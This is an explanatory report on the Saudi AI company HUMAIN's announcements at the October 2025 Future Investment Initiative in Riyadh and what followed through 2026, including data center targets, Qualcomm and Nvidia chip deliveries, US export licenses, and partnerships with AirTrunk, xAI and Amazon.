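# HUMAIN's announcements at the Future Investment Initiative in Riyadh, October 2025, and what followed

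## What was HUMAIN, and what did it announce in Riyadh in October 2025?

HUMAIN is an artificial intelligence company that Saudi Arabia launched in May 2025 through its sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF). The PIF, which invests close to $1 trillion, owns the company. HUMAIN develops data centers, sells computing power, trains AI models that work in Arabic and makes business software that runs on those models. In the last week of October 2025 it announced partnerships, plans and products in Riyadh, most at the Future Investment Initiative (FII), an annual investment conference. Some concerned software already in use, and one was a target for 2034.

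### The company and its owner

PIF gave HUMAIN a broad brief. The May 12 launch release, PIF's *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025), lists data centers, cloud computing, AI models and finished applications, as well as an Arabic large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. HUMAIN was also to coordinate the state's scattered data center projects and buy hardware. PIF later moved an older subsidiary, the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence, into HUMAIN. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is prime minister and chairs PIF, also chairs HUMAIN.

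HUMAIN's chief executive is Tareq Amin, a Jordanian-American technologist who took the job in May 2025. He previously ran Aramco Digital, a subsidiary of the state-backed oil company Saudi Aramco, according to the Milken Institute's profile, *Tareq Amin*. Aramco was also one of the parties to the October announcements.

Martin's *The 'Switzerland' of AI* (2026) describes the founding plan as turning cheap energy, empty land and sovereign money into one of the world's largest computing hubs. Data center companies state size in electrical power, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). Within weeks of the founding, Amin told the *Financial Times* that HUMAIN planned 1.9 GW by 2030 and 6.6 GW by 2034, at a cost of $77 billion at market rates, according to PYMNTS's *Saudi Arabia Unveils $10 Billion VC Fund*. Semafor's *Saudi's AI company HUMAIN plans $10B venture fund* (2025) reported that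 he was already looking for American investors to share the cost.

Before the October conference, HUMAIN had announced four American suppliers, all around the time of President Donald Trump's visit to Riyadh in May. Two of them, Nvidia and AMD, sell AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. NVIDIA (2025) and HUMAIN announced data centers with a projected capacity of up to 500 MW over five years and several hundred thousand Nvidia chips, beginning with 18,000 GB300 chips. AMD (2025) announced that it and HUMAIN would invest up to $10 billion to deploy another 500 MW, also over five years. Qualcomm, a maker of smartphone processors that wanted to enter the data center market, signed a memorandum of understanding. Qualcomm (2025) described an "intent to enter a strategic collaboration" and gave no quantities. Amazon Web Services (AWS), a hyperscaler (a very large cloud company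 that rents or builds data centers), was the fourth supplier. Amazon and HUMAIN announced "plans to invest" more than $5 billion in what they called an AI Zone. None of the four releases disclosed a firm purchase order.

### Why Riyadh, and why that week

PIF, which owns HUMAIN, started FII in 2017, and a royal decree created the FII Institute, the foundation behind the conference, two years later, according to PIF's *About FII Institute*. Journalists often call the event "Davos in the Desert", as Arab News does in *FII9 a 'turning point' as tech and global leaders converge in Riyadh* (2025). HUMAIN was therefore presenting itself at a conference its owner had founded, to the bankers and fund managers whose money it wanted. Amin said openly at the conference that HUMAIN would not pay for its data centers alone, Zawya reported.

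Announcing deals is a large part of the event's purpose. The organizers' programme, FII Institute's *FII 9th Edition 2025*, bills the last day as "where deals are made". Semafor's *Saudi investment deals focus on AI* (2025) reported that PIF's governor, Yasir Al-Rumayyan, put the total over nine editions at around $250 billion. FII Institute's *FII9 Catalyzes Over USD 50 Billion in Global Partnerships* (2025) claimed more than $50 billion for the 2025 edition alone. Both figures are totals of agreements and announcements, so they don't show how much money later moved.

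An announcement at the first edition gave reason for caution. The crown prince unveiled Neom, a $500 billion city in which robots would outnumber people, while the investors Stephen Schwarzman and Masayoshi Son sat beside him and praised it. Bloomberg's *Saudi Arabia’s New Pitch to Wall Street* (2025), published days before the ninth edition, reported that the kingdom was moving away from Neom. At the 2025 event, Schwarzman, who heads the investment firm Blackstone, also praised HUMAIN's data centers.

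### The announcements by date

The main days of the conference ran from October 28 to 30. Two of the items that people tend to file under FII came out on the day before, in other settings:

- October 27, Qualcomm. The company launched two accelerators, the AI200 and AI250, for inference (running a trained model to answer requests, as opposed to training it). In a separate joint release "ahead of" FII, Qualcomm (2025) and HUMAIN wrote that HUMAIN "is targeting" 200 MW of the new systems, starting in 2026.
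- October 27, the Fortune Global Forum, a different business conference in Riyadh. Amin told the audience that HUMAIN planned about 6 GW of data center capacity and was launching a product under the name Humain 1, as Saba and Ramadan (2025) reported for Reuters.

The rest came out at FII itself:

- October 28, AirTrunk. HUMAIN and AirTrunk, an Asia-Pacific data center company that belongs mainly to Blackstone and a Canadian pension fund, "have agreed to establish" a partnership, Blackstone (2025) announced. The first project is one campus in Saudi Arabia at about $3 billion.
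- October 28, Aramco. PIF and Aramco signed a non-binding term sheet, a document that lists the main terms of a deal neither side yet has to complete. Under it Aramco would take a "significant minority stake" in HUMAIN and PIF would keep the majority, according to PIF (2025).
- October 28, HUMAIN One (the Humain 1 of the day before). HUMAIN (2025) presented it as an operating system for companies, in which staff state what they want in ordinary language and software agents carry out the task in personnel, finance or purchasing systems.
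- October 28, a stock market listing. Amin told a news conference that he had "no doubt" HUMAIN would list within three to four years, and that he hoped for both the Saudi exchange and Nasdaq, The Jerusalem Post reported.
- During the conference, the capacity target with a date on it: 6 GW by 2034, in the account of Semafor's *Saudi Arabia’s HUMAIN sharpens AI playbook* (2025).

Some of this was already public. The Qualcomm plan followed up the May memorandum and added a quantity. The 6 GW figure was the 6.6 GW from the *Financial Times* interview, rounded down.

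### How firm was each one?

Headline writers used the word "deal" for most of these items, which hides large differences in what anyone had promised. A scale of seven steps separates them:

1. Stated aim: a company names a target, and nobody has to meet it.
2. Non-binding term sheet: the parties have written down the main terms, and either can still walk away.
3. Agreed partnership: the parties announce that they have agreed to work together, but publish no terms that show who owes what.
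4. Binding contract: someone has a legal duty to buy, build or pay.
5. Financed: lenders or shareholders have committed the money.
6. Under construction: work has started on the site.
7. Operating: people are using the thing.

The order is approximate, because a builder can break ground before the loans close, and a good term sheet may contain more detail than a vaguely worded partnership. As of the end of October 2025, the announcements stood as follows.

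| Announcement | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 GW by 2034 | Stated aim | HUMAIN's own target |
| Listing in three to four years | Stated aim | Amin's forecast to reporters |
| 200 MW of Qualcomm systems | Stated aim, within an agreed partnership | HUMAIN "is targeting" the figure |
| Aramco's stake | Non-binding term sheet | PIF's own description |
| AirTrunk campus | Agreed partnership | The parties "have agreed to establish" it |
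| HUMAIN One | Operating in part | Personnel tools live, by HUMAIN's account |

AirTrunk is the hardest to classify. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blackstone-Backed AirTrunk on Strategic Partnership with HUMAIN* (2025) describes "an agreement" to form a partnership. A law firm's involvement makes it likely that a signed document existed, perhaps with some binding clauses, but the public wording doesn't establish that. The joint release also lists "financing through equity and debt" among the areas of cooperation, which suggests the partners still had to raise the money. The published evidence supports no higher classification than agreed partnership.

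With Qualcomm, the partnership and the quantity need separate treatment. The two companies had plainly agreed to work together, but the 200 MW was HUMAIN's target, with no price or order behind it in the release. Nor could HUMAIN have installed anything yet. In the launch release for the chips, Qualcomm (2025) expected to sell the AI200 from 2026 and the AI250 from 2027. (At the 160 kilowatts per rack that Qualcomm specified, 200 MW would be about 1,250 racks.)

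The purchase was not yet final when Aramco announced it. The release's headline used the word "agree", but the term sheet described in the body still depended on definitive agreements and regulatory approvals.

Only part of HUMAIN One belongs at the top of the scale, and no other item does. A spokesperson told Reuters that HUMAIN had been testing the system internally for payroll and personnel work, according to Arab News' *Saudi PIF-backed Humain set to launch voice-controlled OS* (2025). Amin said at the conference that several government institutions and three PIF companies were also trying it, EnterpriseAM reported. These trials are weak evidence of demand from outside customers because the users were HUMAIN and other parts of the Saudi state. HUMAIN scheduled the video-calling tool for late 2025 and the office suite for early 2026.

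### What the press made of it

Most reports led with HUMAIN's ambition to make Saudi Arabia the third-largest provider of AI infrastructure after the United States and China, and Semafor built its main story from the conference around that phrase. It is not entirely clear what third place would mean. Fortune (2025) tied the rank to a goal of supplying 6% of the world's AI computing power by 2034, but it described HUMAIN itself as the future number three, which compares one company with two national industries. HUMAIN's share also depends on how much everybody else builds, so it could reach 6 GW and still miss 6%. The plans announced with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm total 1.2 GW, a fifth of the 6 GW, if all of them are carried out in full.

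Some regional coverage stayed very close to the company's own text. Alomar (2025), in *PIF-backed AI firm Humain unveils next-generation agentic operating system at FII*, lightly reworded the HUMAIN One release and included Amin's quotations. Al Majalla's *HUMAIN* was even more favorable, calling the product potentially the "beating heart" of the country's digital transformation. It also made an important error, giving the AirTrunk campus a capacity equal to "six major power plants", apparently by conflating the $3 billion project with the company-wide 6 GW target. The joint release gives no capacity for the campus. At Amin's May estimate of about $12 billion per gigawatt, $3 billion would pay for roughly a quarter of a gigawatt.

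Semafor, a more careful outlet, also made a mistake. Its main story said HUMAIN would deploy the 200 MW of Qualcomm systems "by next year", while the release said "starting in 2026". Semafor's list of the conference's deals, published the same day, got the wording right. Qualcomm's shares reached a 15-month high on the day of the launch, according to Bloomberg's *Qualcomm Soars After Taking Aim at Nvidia With New AI Chips* (2025), which named HUMAIN as the first customer.

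Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Riyadh’s Humain Ink $3 Billion Data Center Deal* (2025) goes beyond the releases and reports that Amin expected the AirTrunk effort to grow and perhaps to bring in other firms, such as the asset manager BlackRock. This is consistent with the funding still being open at the time.

In an AFP article from that week, *Saudi chases AI ambitions with homegrown firm pitched to global investors*, Alsaar and El-Tabei (2025) set HUMAIN's plans against fears of an AI investment bubble and the head start of the neighboring United Arab Emirates. Robert Mogielnicki of the Arab Gulf States Institute told them that young Saudi technology companies were trying to assure audiences that the kingdom's ambitions were "very real, feasible, and exciting", and that the Emirates' pace made this more urgent. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security pointed to a shortage of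 AI specialists and the more basic problem that Saudi money would be of little use without Washington's permission to buy the chips.

That permission is an export license, which the US government must grant before a company can ship advanced AI chips to a buyer such as HUMAIN. Semafor noted that the Trump administration had not yet publicly approved the Nvidia exports from the May announcement. This was probably the most important point in the coverage, since HUMAIN's largest computing plans all depended on American chips. Amin professed confidence, and in Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025) he described detailed guarantees to American officials, including a promise never to buy equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Three weeks later he was on his way to the White House to argue for approval, according to Bloomberg's *MBS’s Pivot to AI Hinges on Trump Deal to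 Import US Chips* (2025). Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reported that on November 19 the Commerce Department confirmed a first approval, with security and reporting conditions, for chips equivalent to 35,000 GB300s. That was enough for the 18,000-chip first phase of the Nvidia plan, but well short of the several hundred thousand chips in the full plan.

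## What became of the AirTrunk campus and the data center targets?

Almost no public news about the AirTrunk campus has appeared since October 28, 2025. As of early December 2026, neither AirTrunk, Blackstone nor the trade press appears to have reported a site, a loan, a groundbreaking or a customer for it. HUMAIN advanced other projects in that time. It started construction on the Red Sea coast with a Saudi developer, asked contractors to bid for a site in Riyadh, and signed financing agreements worth $667 million with a state fund. HUMAIN doesn't seem to have published how much capacity it operates, and its target for 2030 rose from 1.9 GW to 3 GW within two months.

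### What HUMAIN and AirTrunk agreed

AirTrunk, which mainly serves large cloud and AI companies, opened a site in western Sydney in 2017 and later expanded to Japan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia, according to Capital Brief's *AirTrunk to invest in Saudi Arabia with local partner*. Blackstone and its Canadian partner bought AirTrunk in 2024 at a valuation of more than A$24 billion, and AirTrunk's founder, Robin Khuda, kept a minority stake. Saudi Arabia would be the company's first market in the Middle East. A spokesperson said AirTrunk had never entered a market through a strategic partnership before.

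The joint release that Blackstone published divides the work only loosely. HUMAIN would "lead national efforts" to deliver AI infrastructure, while Blackstone and AirTrunk would "lead development" and bring expertise and investment capacity. All three would cooperate on designing, building and running the data centers, raising equity and debt, and finding customers among hyperscalers and other businesses. AirTrunk would fairly clearly be the developer, but HUMAIN's role could be anything from supplying land and power to dealing with ministries.

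The release gives no site, capacity, start date, completion date or customer. It describes the first project as involving "an approximately US$3 billion investment" but doesn't identify who would provide the money. Capital Brief noted that the partners also had not disclosed the total they planned to invest, whether they had set up a joint company, or which of them would have majority control.

Reporters described this with very different degrees of certainty. IPE Real Assets, a property investment publication, stayed close to the original and wrote that the parties "aim to develop" a long-term partnership. Arab News wrote in *Humain partners with AirTrunk for $3bn data center investment in Saudi Arabia* (2025) that the agreement "will see" a $3 billion investment. Global Construction Review went furthest with its headline, *Blackstone firm launches $3bn Saudi data centre venture*, which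 suggests that the money was in place and the project had begun. Amin's remark to Bloomberg that firms such as BlackRock might eventually join fits the cautious wording better.

Construction had probably not begun by December 2026. HUMAIN has been quick to publicize groundbreakings elsewhere and would probably have publicized this one. The lack of news since then does not mean the partners dropped the deal, because developers often have little to announce while they look for land, a power connection and a first large tenant.

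### The sites where construction has started

HUMAIN had broken ground on its first data centers before the conference, in August 2025, in Riyadh and the eastern city of Dammam, according to Bloomberg's *Saudi's Humain to Open Data Centers With US Chips in 2026* (2025). Amin expected both to launch in the second quarter of 2026, with an initial capacity of up to 100 MW each. That quarter has passed, and there seems to be no public confirmation that either site opened. The lack of news is more concerning here than for the AirTrunk campus, because HUMAIN had given a launch date for these two sites.

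The best-documented project is at Oxagon, Neom's industrial city. On August 31, 2026, HUMAIN and DataVolt, a Saudi data center developer, announced that they had started building there (NEOM, *HUMAIN partners with DataVolt to jointly develop 100MW*, 2026). They are jointly developing 100 MW, which they expect to be available in 2028. This is part of a 360 MW first phase, and DataVolt plans to expand the whole campus to 1.5 GW.

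The Oxagon plan also shrank before construction. Under the original agreement, which NEOM and DataVolt signed in February 2025, before HUMAIN existed, DataVolt was to invest an initial $5 billion and have the first phase running by 2028 (NEOM, 2025). That phase was to be 1.5 GW, according to *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) in MEED, a business publication that tracks Middle Eastern construction contracts. Eighteen months after the signing, the first phase was 360 MW, and only 100 MW of that was scheduled for 2028, over 90% less than the developers had originally expected for that year.

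In October 2026 the project found a likely tenant in Nebius, a Dutch company that rents out computing power for AI, which would take up to 50 MW. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) calls the agreement preliminary, so Nebius was still a prospective customer despite the headline. Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus* describes a "preliminary framework agreement" covering half of the first 100 MW. According to ServerNews' *Nebius арендует до 50 МВт в дата-центре в городе будущего Неом* (2026), a Russian report that draws on the trade site Datacenter Dynamics, a DataVolt representative said that talks with Nebius had reached an advanced stage within six weeks of the start of construction.

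Arab News also reported that operations would begin in phases from the fourth quarter of 2027, earlier than the opening date in the August release. The two dates could both be right if a first portion opens in late 2027 and the full 100 MW follows in 2028, but the companies may instead have moved the schedule forward to suit Nebius.

On the same day, The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported 50 MW for an unnamed American customer. This is probably separate from the Nebius arrangement of the same size, since Nebius is Dutch.

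### Tenders, contracts and loans

Two further projects had reached the contracting stage by the autumn of 2026. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reported on October 16 that HUMAIN was inviting bids to build a 100 MW data center called Al-Saad, with an option to expand it to 200 MW. The contract, which MEED estimated at $1 billion, covers engineering, procurement and construction, so one contractor would design the facility, buy the equipment and materials, and build it. A tender is a serious step because preparing one takes detailed technical work, but HUMAIN is not committed to building the data center until it signs a contract with a bidder.

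The other project, a 6 GW HUMAIN campus, would be far larger and would meet the company's entire 2034 target by itself. In September a contractor won the infrastructure work for the campus, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026). The award covers only that infrastructure, not construction of the full 6 GW. HUMAIN is using early contractor involvement, in which the client brings in a builder before the design is finished and usually before the two have agreed on a final price. HUMAIN may so far have committed to little more than planning and preparatory work.

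MEED's Al-Saad estimate of $1 billion for 100 MW comes to $10 million per MW. At that rate, $3 billion would build an AirTrunk campus of about 300 MW. This is a rough guess, because MEED's estimate covers one site, predates any contract award and leaves out the AI chips. AirTrunk may also build more cheaply or spend part of the money on land and power lines. Amin's cost estimate implies a similar size, a quarter of a gigawatt, which suggests that his figure also left out most of the cost of chips. If the partners had to buy chips out of the same $3 billion, the campus would be much smaller.

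At the same cost per megawatt, the original Oxagon plan looks optimistic. DataVolt's $5 billion would build about 500 MW, which is a third of the 1.5 GW in the 2025 agreement and not far above the 360 MW in the current first phase.

Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported on November 9 that HUMAIN and the National Infrastructure Fund (Infra) had signed financing agreements worth 2.5 billion riyals ($667 million). HUMAIN can use the money to buy AI chips and to build substations and grid connections. The agreements follow a January framework that outlined up to $1.2 billion for 250 MW of data center capacity, so financing for a little over half of that sum had been signed by November.

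The $1.2 billion, or $4.8 million per MW, would cover only part of the 250 MW. It is less than half the construction cost per MW at Al-Saad, before counting chips, so HUMAIN would have to find the rest elsewhere. Infra is also a Saudi state fund, chaired by the economy minister, so its loans move money from one part of the state to another. They are not evidence that private lenders were willing to finance the buildout, which is what Amin had gone to the conference to encourage.

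### The xAI project

HUMAIN's largest announced single site with a named customer is a data center for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Musk presented it in Washington on November 19, 2025, three weeks after the Riyadh conference, alongside Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI to Build 500 Megawatt Data Center in Saudi Arabia* (2025) reported that xAI "plans to develop" the data center with HUMAIN, using Nvidia chips. EnterpriseAM reported that the companies intended it as the start of a network of data centers.

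As with AirTrunk, it is unclear who would build and pay for the xAI data center. In Bloomberg's account, xAI develops the site with HUMAIN, but Kahn (2025), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang earnings call namechecked Saudi AI company Humain*, describes a deal to build a data center for xAI, which would make HUMAIN the landlord. Huang told investors that Nvidia, the project's chip supplier, had brought the opportunity to Saudi Arabia through its partnership with Musk. The companies would also deploy xAI's Grok models across the kingdom and build them into HUMAIN One, according to Blackridge Research's *HUMAIN & xAI Partner to Develop Data Center in Saudi Arabia*, which reposted the announcement.

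The announcement described a framework agreement, so the project is at about the same stage as AirTrunk, an agreed partnership, but it also has a published capacity and a customer. In September 2026, *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) still listed xAI among the partnerships HUMAIN had secured.

### What HUMAIN operates today

HUMAIN runs data centers, but their size is unclear. In August 2025, Amin told Semafor that the company had sold out all the capacity of its existing data centers and those under construction (*PIF's AI unit has already sold out its data center capacity*). He also described an inference hub that HUMAIN hosts with Groq, an American chip company unrelated to xAI's Grok. The two companies call it the world's largest and say it has users in more than 130 countries. None of these claims includes a figure in megawatts, and "sold out" could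 describe a very small amount of capacity.

Saudi Arabia had 467 MW of data center capacity in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021, according to official data cited by Hancock. HUMAIN's share must have been well below that, because telecom companies and other operators run data centers there too. If the Riyadh and Dammam sites opened on time and at full size, they would have added up to 200 MW after that count. The xAI site alone, at 500 MW, would exceed the kingdom's total capacity in early 2026.

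### The targets

HUMAIN's targets have changed several times in public:

| When | Target for 2030 | Target for 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1.9 GW | 6.6 GW |
| October 2025 | none in the conference coverage | about 6 GW |
| September 2026 | 1.9 GW | over 6 GW |
| November 2026 | 3 GW | none in the report of the loans |

The 2034 figure has barely changed. The 2030 figure stayed the same for sixteen months, then rose by more than half between Hancock's article of September 9 and the Arab News report of the Infra loans on November 9. Part of the increase may come from a change in measure, since the lower target was for "AI computing capacity" and the higher one was for data center capacity, which normally includes the power for cooling and other equipment. But HUMAIN probably also raised its ambition, because that overhead would have to add almost 60% to the power the computers use to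 explain the whole increase, which is a lot for a new data center.

Both versions of the target require HUMAIN to add capacity much faster than all of Saudi Arabia has so far. The country added about 400 MW from 2021 to early 2026, or less than 100 MW a year. Even if HUMAIN owned all 467 MW of the country's capacity, it would have to add about 300 MW a year to reach 1.9 GW by the end of 2030, or about 530 MW a year to reach 3 GW.

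The named projects cover less than half of even the lower target. Riyadh and Dammam (200 MW), the first part of Oxagon (100 MW), Al-Saad (100 MW) and xAI (500 MW) total 900 MW. The Al-Saad option and the rest of Oxagon's first phase would bring the total to 1.26 GW, and a 300 MW AirTrunk campus would bring it to 1.56 GW. The chip plans with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm don't add to this, because the chips would go inside data centers like these. Only 300 MW of the total is at sites where HUMAIN has announced a start of construction. The rest of the 2030 target would have to come from the 6 GW campus, the site planned with Amazon, or projects HUMAIN has not yet announced. This may be possible, because large data centers can be built in two or three years once power and money are available, but HUMAIN would need to start most of the work by about 2028.

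In 2026 the war between the United States and Iran added another risk. HUMAIN told Bloomberg in early September that its timeline remained on track despite the war, Hancock reported. The Oxagon groundbreaking and the Al-Saad tender both came after the war began, so it didn't stop the company from starting new work. It is less clear whether the war delayed work already under way. Amin had expected two sites to open in the second quarter of 2026, including one in Dammam, on the Gulf coast facing Iran. No opening has been announced for either, so little supports HUMAIN's assurance apart from targets that are still years away.

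## Did the Qualcomm chips and the cloud deals follow?

Qualcomm began shipping hardware to HUMAIN in early 2026, but the only delivery on public record is 1,024 AI100 accelerators, an older model that Qualcomm unveiled in 2019. At most, these would account for little more than 1% of the 200 MW target, and no public source seems to state how many megawatts HUMAIN has installed. Amazon announced a far larger plan with HUMAIN three weeks after the conference but gave no dates. Of the chip suppliers, Nvidia had the most detailed schedule by October 2026.

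### What Qualcomm was selling

According to Jacobs in *Qualcomm steps into the AI infrastructure race*, Qualcomm's two inference accelerators, the AI200 and AI250, have 768 GB of memory per card, more than comparable Nvidia and AMD products had at the time.

Large memory suits inference because a language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip reads through the model's weights, the numbers set in training. The weights therefore have to stay in memory throughout, along with a record of the conversation so far. At one byte per weight, a model with 700 billion weights needs about 700 GB and would just fit on one AI200 card. On cards with less memory, the operator has to split the model across several of them, and passing data between them takes time and power.

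The chip also has to read that memory quickly. Qualcomm chose LPDDR, the memory used in smartphones, which is cheaper but slower than the stacked memory in Nvidia's chips. The rack figures in Qualcomm's *AI200* imply about 7.4 terabytes per second for each card. At that speed, a model that filled the card would generate roughly ten tokens a second for a single user, though many large models would run faster because they read only part of their weights for each token. The AI250 has the same capacity, but Qualcomm's *AI250* gives its effective speed as 133 terabytes per second, 18 times as fast, which Qualcomm achieves by stacking memory and computing circuits together.

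Qualcomm has since lowered the power rating of an AI200 rack from 160 kW to 140 kW and disclosed that each rack holds 56 cards. At 140 kW per rack, the 200 MW target comes to about 1,430 racks (up from 1,250) and 80,000 cards. Both totals would be lower if the 200 MW also has to cover cooling.

### What HUMAIN committed to

HUMAIN's target of 200 MW "starting in 2026" has a start date but no completion date, so installing a single rack in December 2026 would arguably meet it. Jacobs reported that Qualcomm also declined to disclose prices. The law firm Covington (2025) announced that it had advised Qualcomm on the "transaction", so the companies probably signed some agreement, but the notice repeats the word "targeting" and mentions no further obligation.

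Later accounts made the plan sound firmer, starting with Semafor's "by next year". Qualcomm dropped the word "targeting" in November 2025, when it announced an engineering center at HUMAIN's offices in Riyadh. It planned to open the center that December to support "HUMAIN's roll-out of 200 megawatts". In February, Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN deploys 1,024 Qualcomm AI 100 accelerators* said the data center would reach 200 MW during 2026.

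On Qualcomm's November earnings call, Samik Chatterjee of JPMorgan cited costs of $30 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt for AI training clusters and asked what HUMAIN's 200 MW would mean for revenue (Qualcomm, 2025). At that rate, 200 MW would cost $6 billion to $8 billion, though Qualcomm was promising cheaper systems and would not receive all of the money.

Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon, gave no figure for HUMAIN, but said that work with HUMAIN and progress on the accelerators had brought forward the first material data center revenue by a year, to fiscal 2027. That fiscal year began around the end of September 2026, so Qualcomm didn't expect large sales to HUMAIN for most of 2026. This is hard to reconcile with 200 MW by December.

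### The chips that arrived

On the next call, on February 4, 2026, Amon said HUMAIN was the only data center customer Qualcomm had announced. He said the work was "progressing well" and "We have started shipping" (Qualcomm, 2026), but he did not say which chips.

Later that month, Amin wrote on LinkedIn that HUMAIN was installing racks of AI100 accelerators, according to *HUMAIN begins installing Qualcomm AI racks at data center* (Ismail, 2026). The October release had not mentioned the AI100, and in November Amon had described Qualcomm's work with that chip as "early experimentation" that helped it develop software. But the note about the engineering center had referred more broadly to "Cloud AI solutions" instead of the AI200 and AI250, and that term could include the older AI100.

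Ferreira, in *Qualcomm's 2019-vintage AI100 chip finally scores a major deployment*, was unimpressed. The top version of the AI100 has 128 GB of memory, a sixth of what an AI200 card has, which restricts it to much smaller models. Ferreira suggested that HUMAIN had bought what it could get while the newest chips were on back order. A simpler explanation is that the AI200 wasn't ready, since Qualcomm expected to release it only in late 2026. The older racks would at least let engineers prepare the site and move software onto Qualcomm hardware.

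The delivery was small in any case. An AI200 rack draws 2.5 kW per card, including everything else in the rack. At that rate, 1,024 AI100 cards would draw about 2.6 MW, and they probably draw far less.

Any newer chips HUMAIN may have received since are almost certainly AI200s, because Qualcomm (2026) announced in June that it expected to provide commercial samples of the AI250 in mid-2027. Customers normally test samples before ordering in volume, so large AI250 deliveries are unlikely before late 2027.

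HUMAIN also became less prominent in Qualcomm's data center plans during 2026. In its April results, Qualcomm (2026) highlighted a custom chip project with an unnamed hyperscaler. In June it announced that Meta planned to use its data center processors, and it listed HUMAIN among more than 35 companies that supported the new product line.

### Adobe's workloads

Adobe is the first outside customer for the Qualcomm systems. Qualcomm's *Adobe Becomes First Global Software Company to Migrate AI Workloads* (2026), published on August 31, announced that Adobe would move its regional "data captioning" onto HUMAIN's infrastructure. Captioning presumably means generating text descriptions of images and other material. The three companies first announced the collaboration in November 2025.

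It is unclear whether the work had started. The headline is in the present tense, but the first sentence says Adobe "will become" the first such customer. Middle East AI News reported that the workloads "are now running" in Saudi Arabia. It listed the companies as its sources, so they may have confirmed this, or it may just have read the headline literally. The safest conclusion is that the move was under way by the end of August.

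The type of chip is also uncertain. The release refers to "Dragonfly" accelerators, a brand Qualcomm introduced in June for the AI200, AI250 and a planned AI300. Qualcomm's *Data Center* lists the AI100 without that name. Taken literally, the release means Adobe is using AI200s, since the AI250 was not yet available even as a sample. But the February report had already named Adobe as the first customer of the AI100 facility, and neither company seems to have announced an AI200 delivery, though one would have been a milestone for both. The AI100 is therefore the likelier chip, with the new brand name applied loosely, but this is an inference.

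Adobe's choice is better evidence of demand than HUMAIN's trials with Saudi state bodies, but Adobe also had commercial reasons to place some work with HUMAIN. At the same event, it expanded a partnership with HUMAIN and the Saudi communications ministry that would give more than 27 million citizens and residents free access to Adobe software. Middle East AI News valued that commitment at over $4 billion. Neither Adobe nor HUMAIN disclosed how much computing the captioning needs.

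### Why export licenses mattered

The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to the Gulf partly to keep them from reaching China, The American Bazaar explained. Saudi Arabia was a difficult case because it had defense technology agreements with China, and Aramco had spoken openly about using models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Fortune reported.

On November 19, 2025, the US Commerce Department approved exports of "the equivalent of up to 35,000" GB300 chips, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Some summaries, including *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025), omitted the word "equivalent". The word matters because it suggests a limit on total computing power, which chips from AMD or Qualcomm might also count toward. The statement doesn't explain how the department would calculate equivalence between different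 companies' chips.

The approval was small compared with HUMAIN's plans. Its October 2026 plan with Nvidia includes 14 MW for about 6,000 Blackwell chips, the same generation as the GB300, or about 2.3 kW per chip. At that rate, 35,000 GB300s would use roughly 80 MW if each counts as one chip, while HUMAIN's plans with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm total 1.2 GW. On the day of the approval, HUMAIN (2025) announced that it would deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, 17 times as many as the license covered. Some were for data centers in the United States, where HUMAIN would not need an export license, but the release's headline figures don't separate these from the chips for Saudi Arabia.

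The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) described the approval as a regulatory precedent, which may be its main value to HUMAIN. The Commerce Department promised to keep supporting such exports but said it would continuously monitor whether HUMAIN met its conditions. HUMAIN would need Washington's continued approval to get the rest of its chips.

### Amazon and Google

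Amin said at FII that HUMAIN was in talks with AWS and Google, according to Semafor. The AWS talks led Amazon and HUMAIN to announce, on the day of the export approval, "plans to provide, deploy and manage up to 150,000 AI accelerators" at the AI Zone in Riyadh, which they had first announced in May. The site would use Nvidia's GB300s and Amazon's own AI chip, Trainium. HUMAIN would also resell AWS services, and AWS would become HUMAIN's preferred AI partner.

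This added a chip count to the May plan, but the release gives no opening date, chip schedule or new sum of money. If all 150,000 chips were GB300s, they would need about 350 MW at the same 2.3 kW each, not far below the country's data center capacity in early 2026. They would also be more than four times the number allowed by HUMAIN's November license, so the full plan depended on further approvals for HUMAIN or Amazon.

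Combs (2026) reported in *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* at the end of August that Amazon's cloud project in Saudi Arabia was ready to launch that year. This probably refers to the AWS Region, a group of ordinary cloud data centers that Amazon lists separately among its planned openings. The report is an encouraging sign of Amazon's commitment to the country but weak evidence of progress on the AI Zone.

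The outcome of the Google talks is unclear. The headline of HUMAIN's November announcement with Nvidia listed xAI, AWS and a company called Global AI as partners, but not Google.

### Nvidia, AMD and Cisco

HUMAIN announced an expansion with AMD and Cisco, a maker of network equipment, at the LEAP technology conference in Riyadh on August 31, 2026. The Nvidia plan that followed in October is more informative because it has phases and dates. It covers up to 84 MW and about 27,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), which drew partly on The National:

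| Part of the plan | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell Ultra chips | 14 MW, about 6,000 chips | From the fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Vera Rubin chips for an unnamed US customer | 50 MW | June 2027 |
| Vera Rubin chips for HUMAIN's own cloud service | 20 MW | July or August 2027 |

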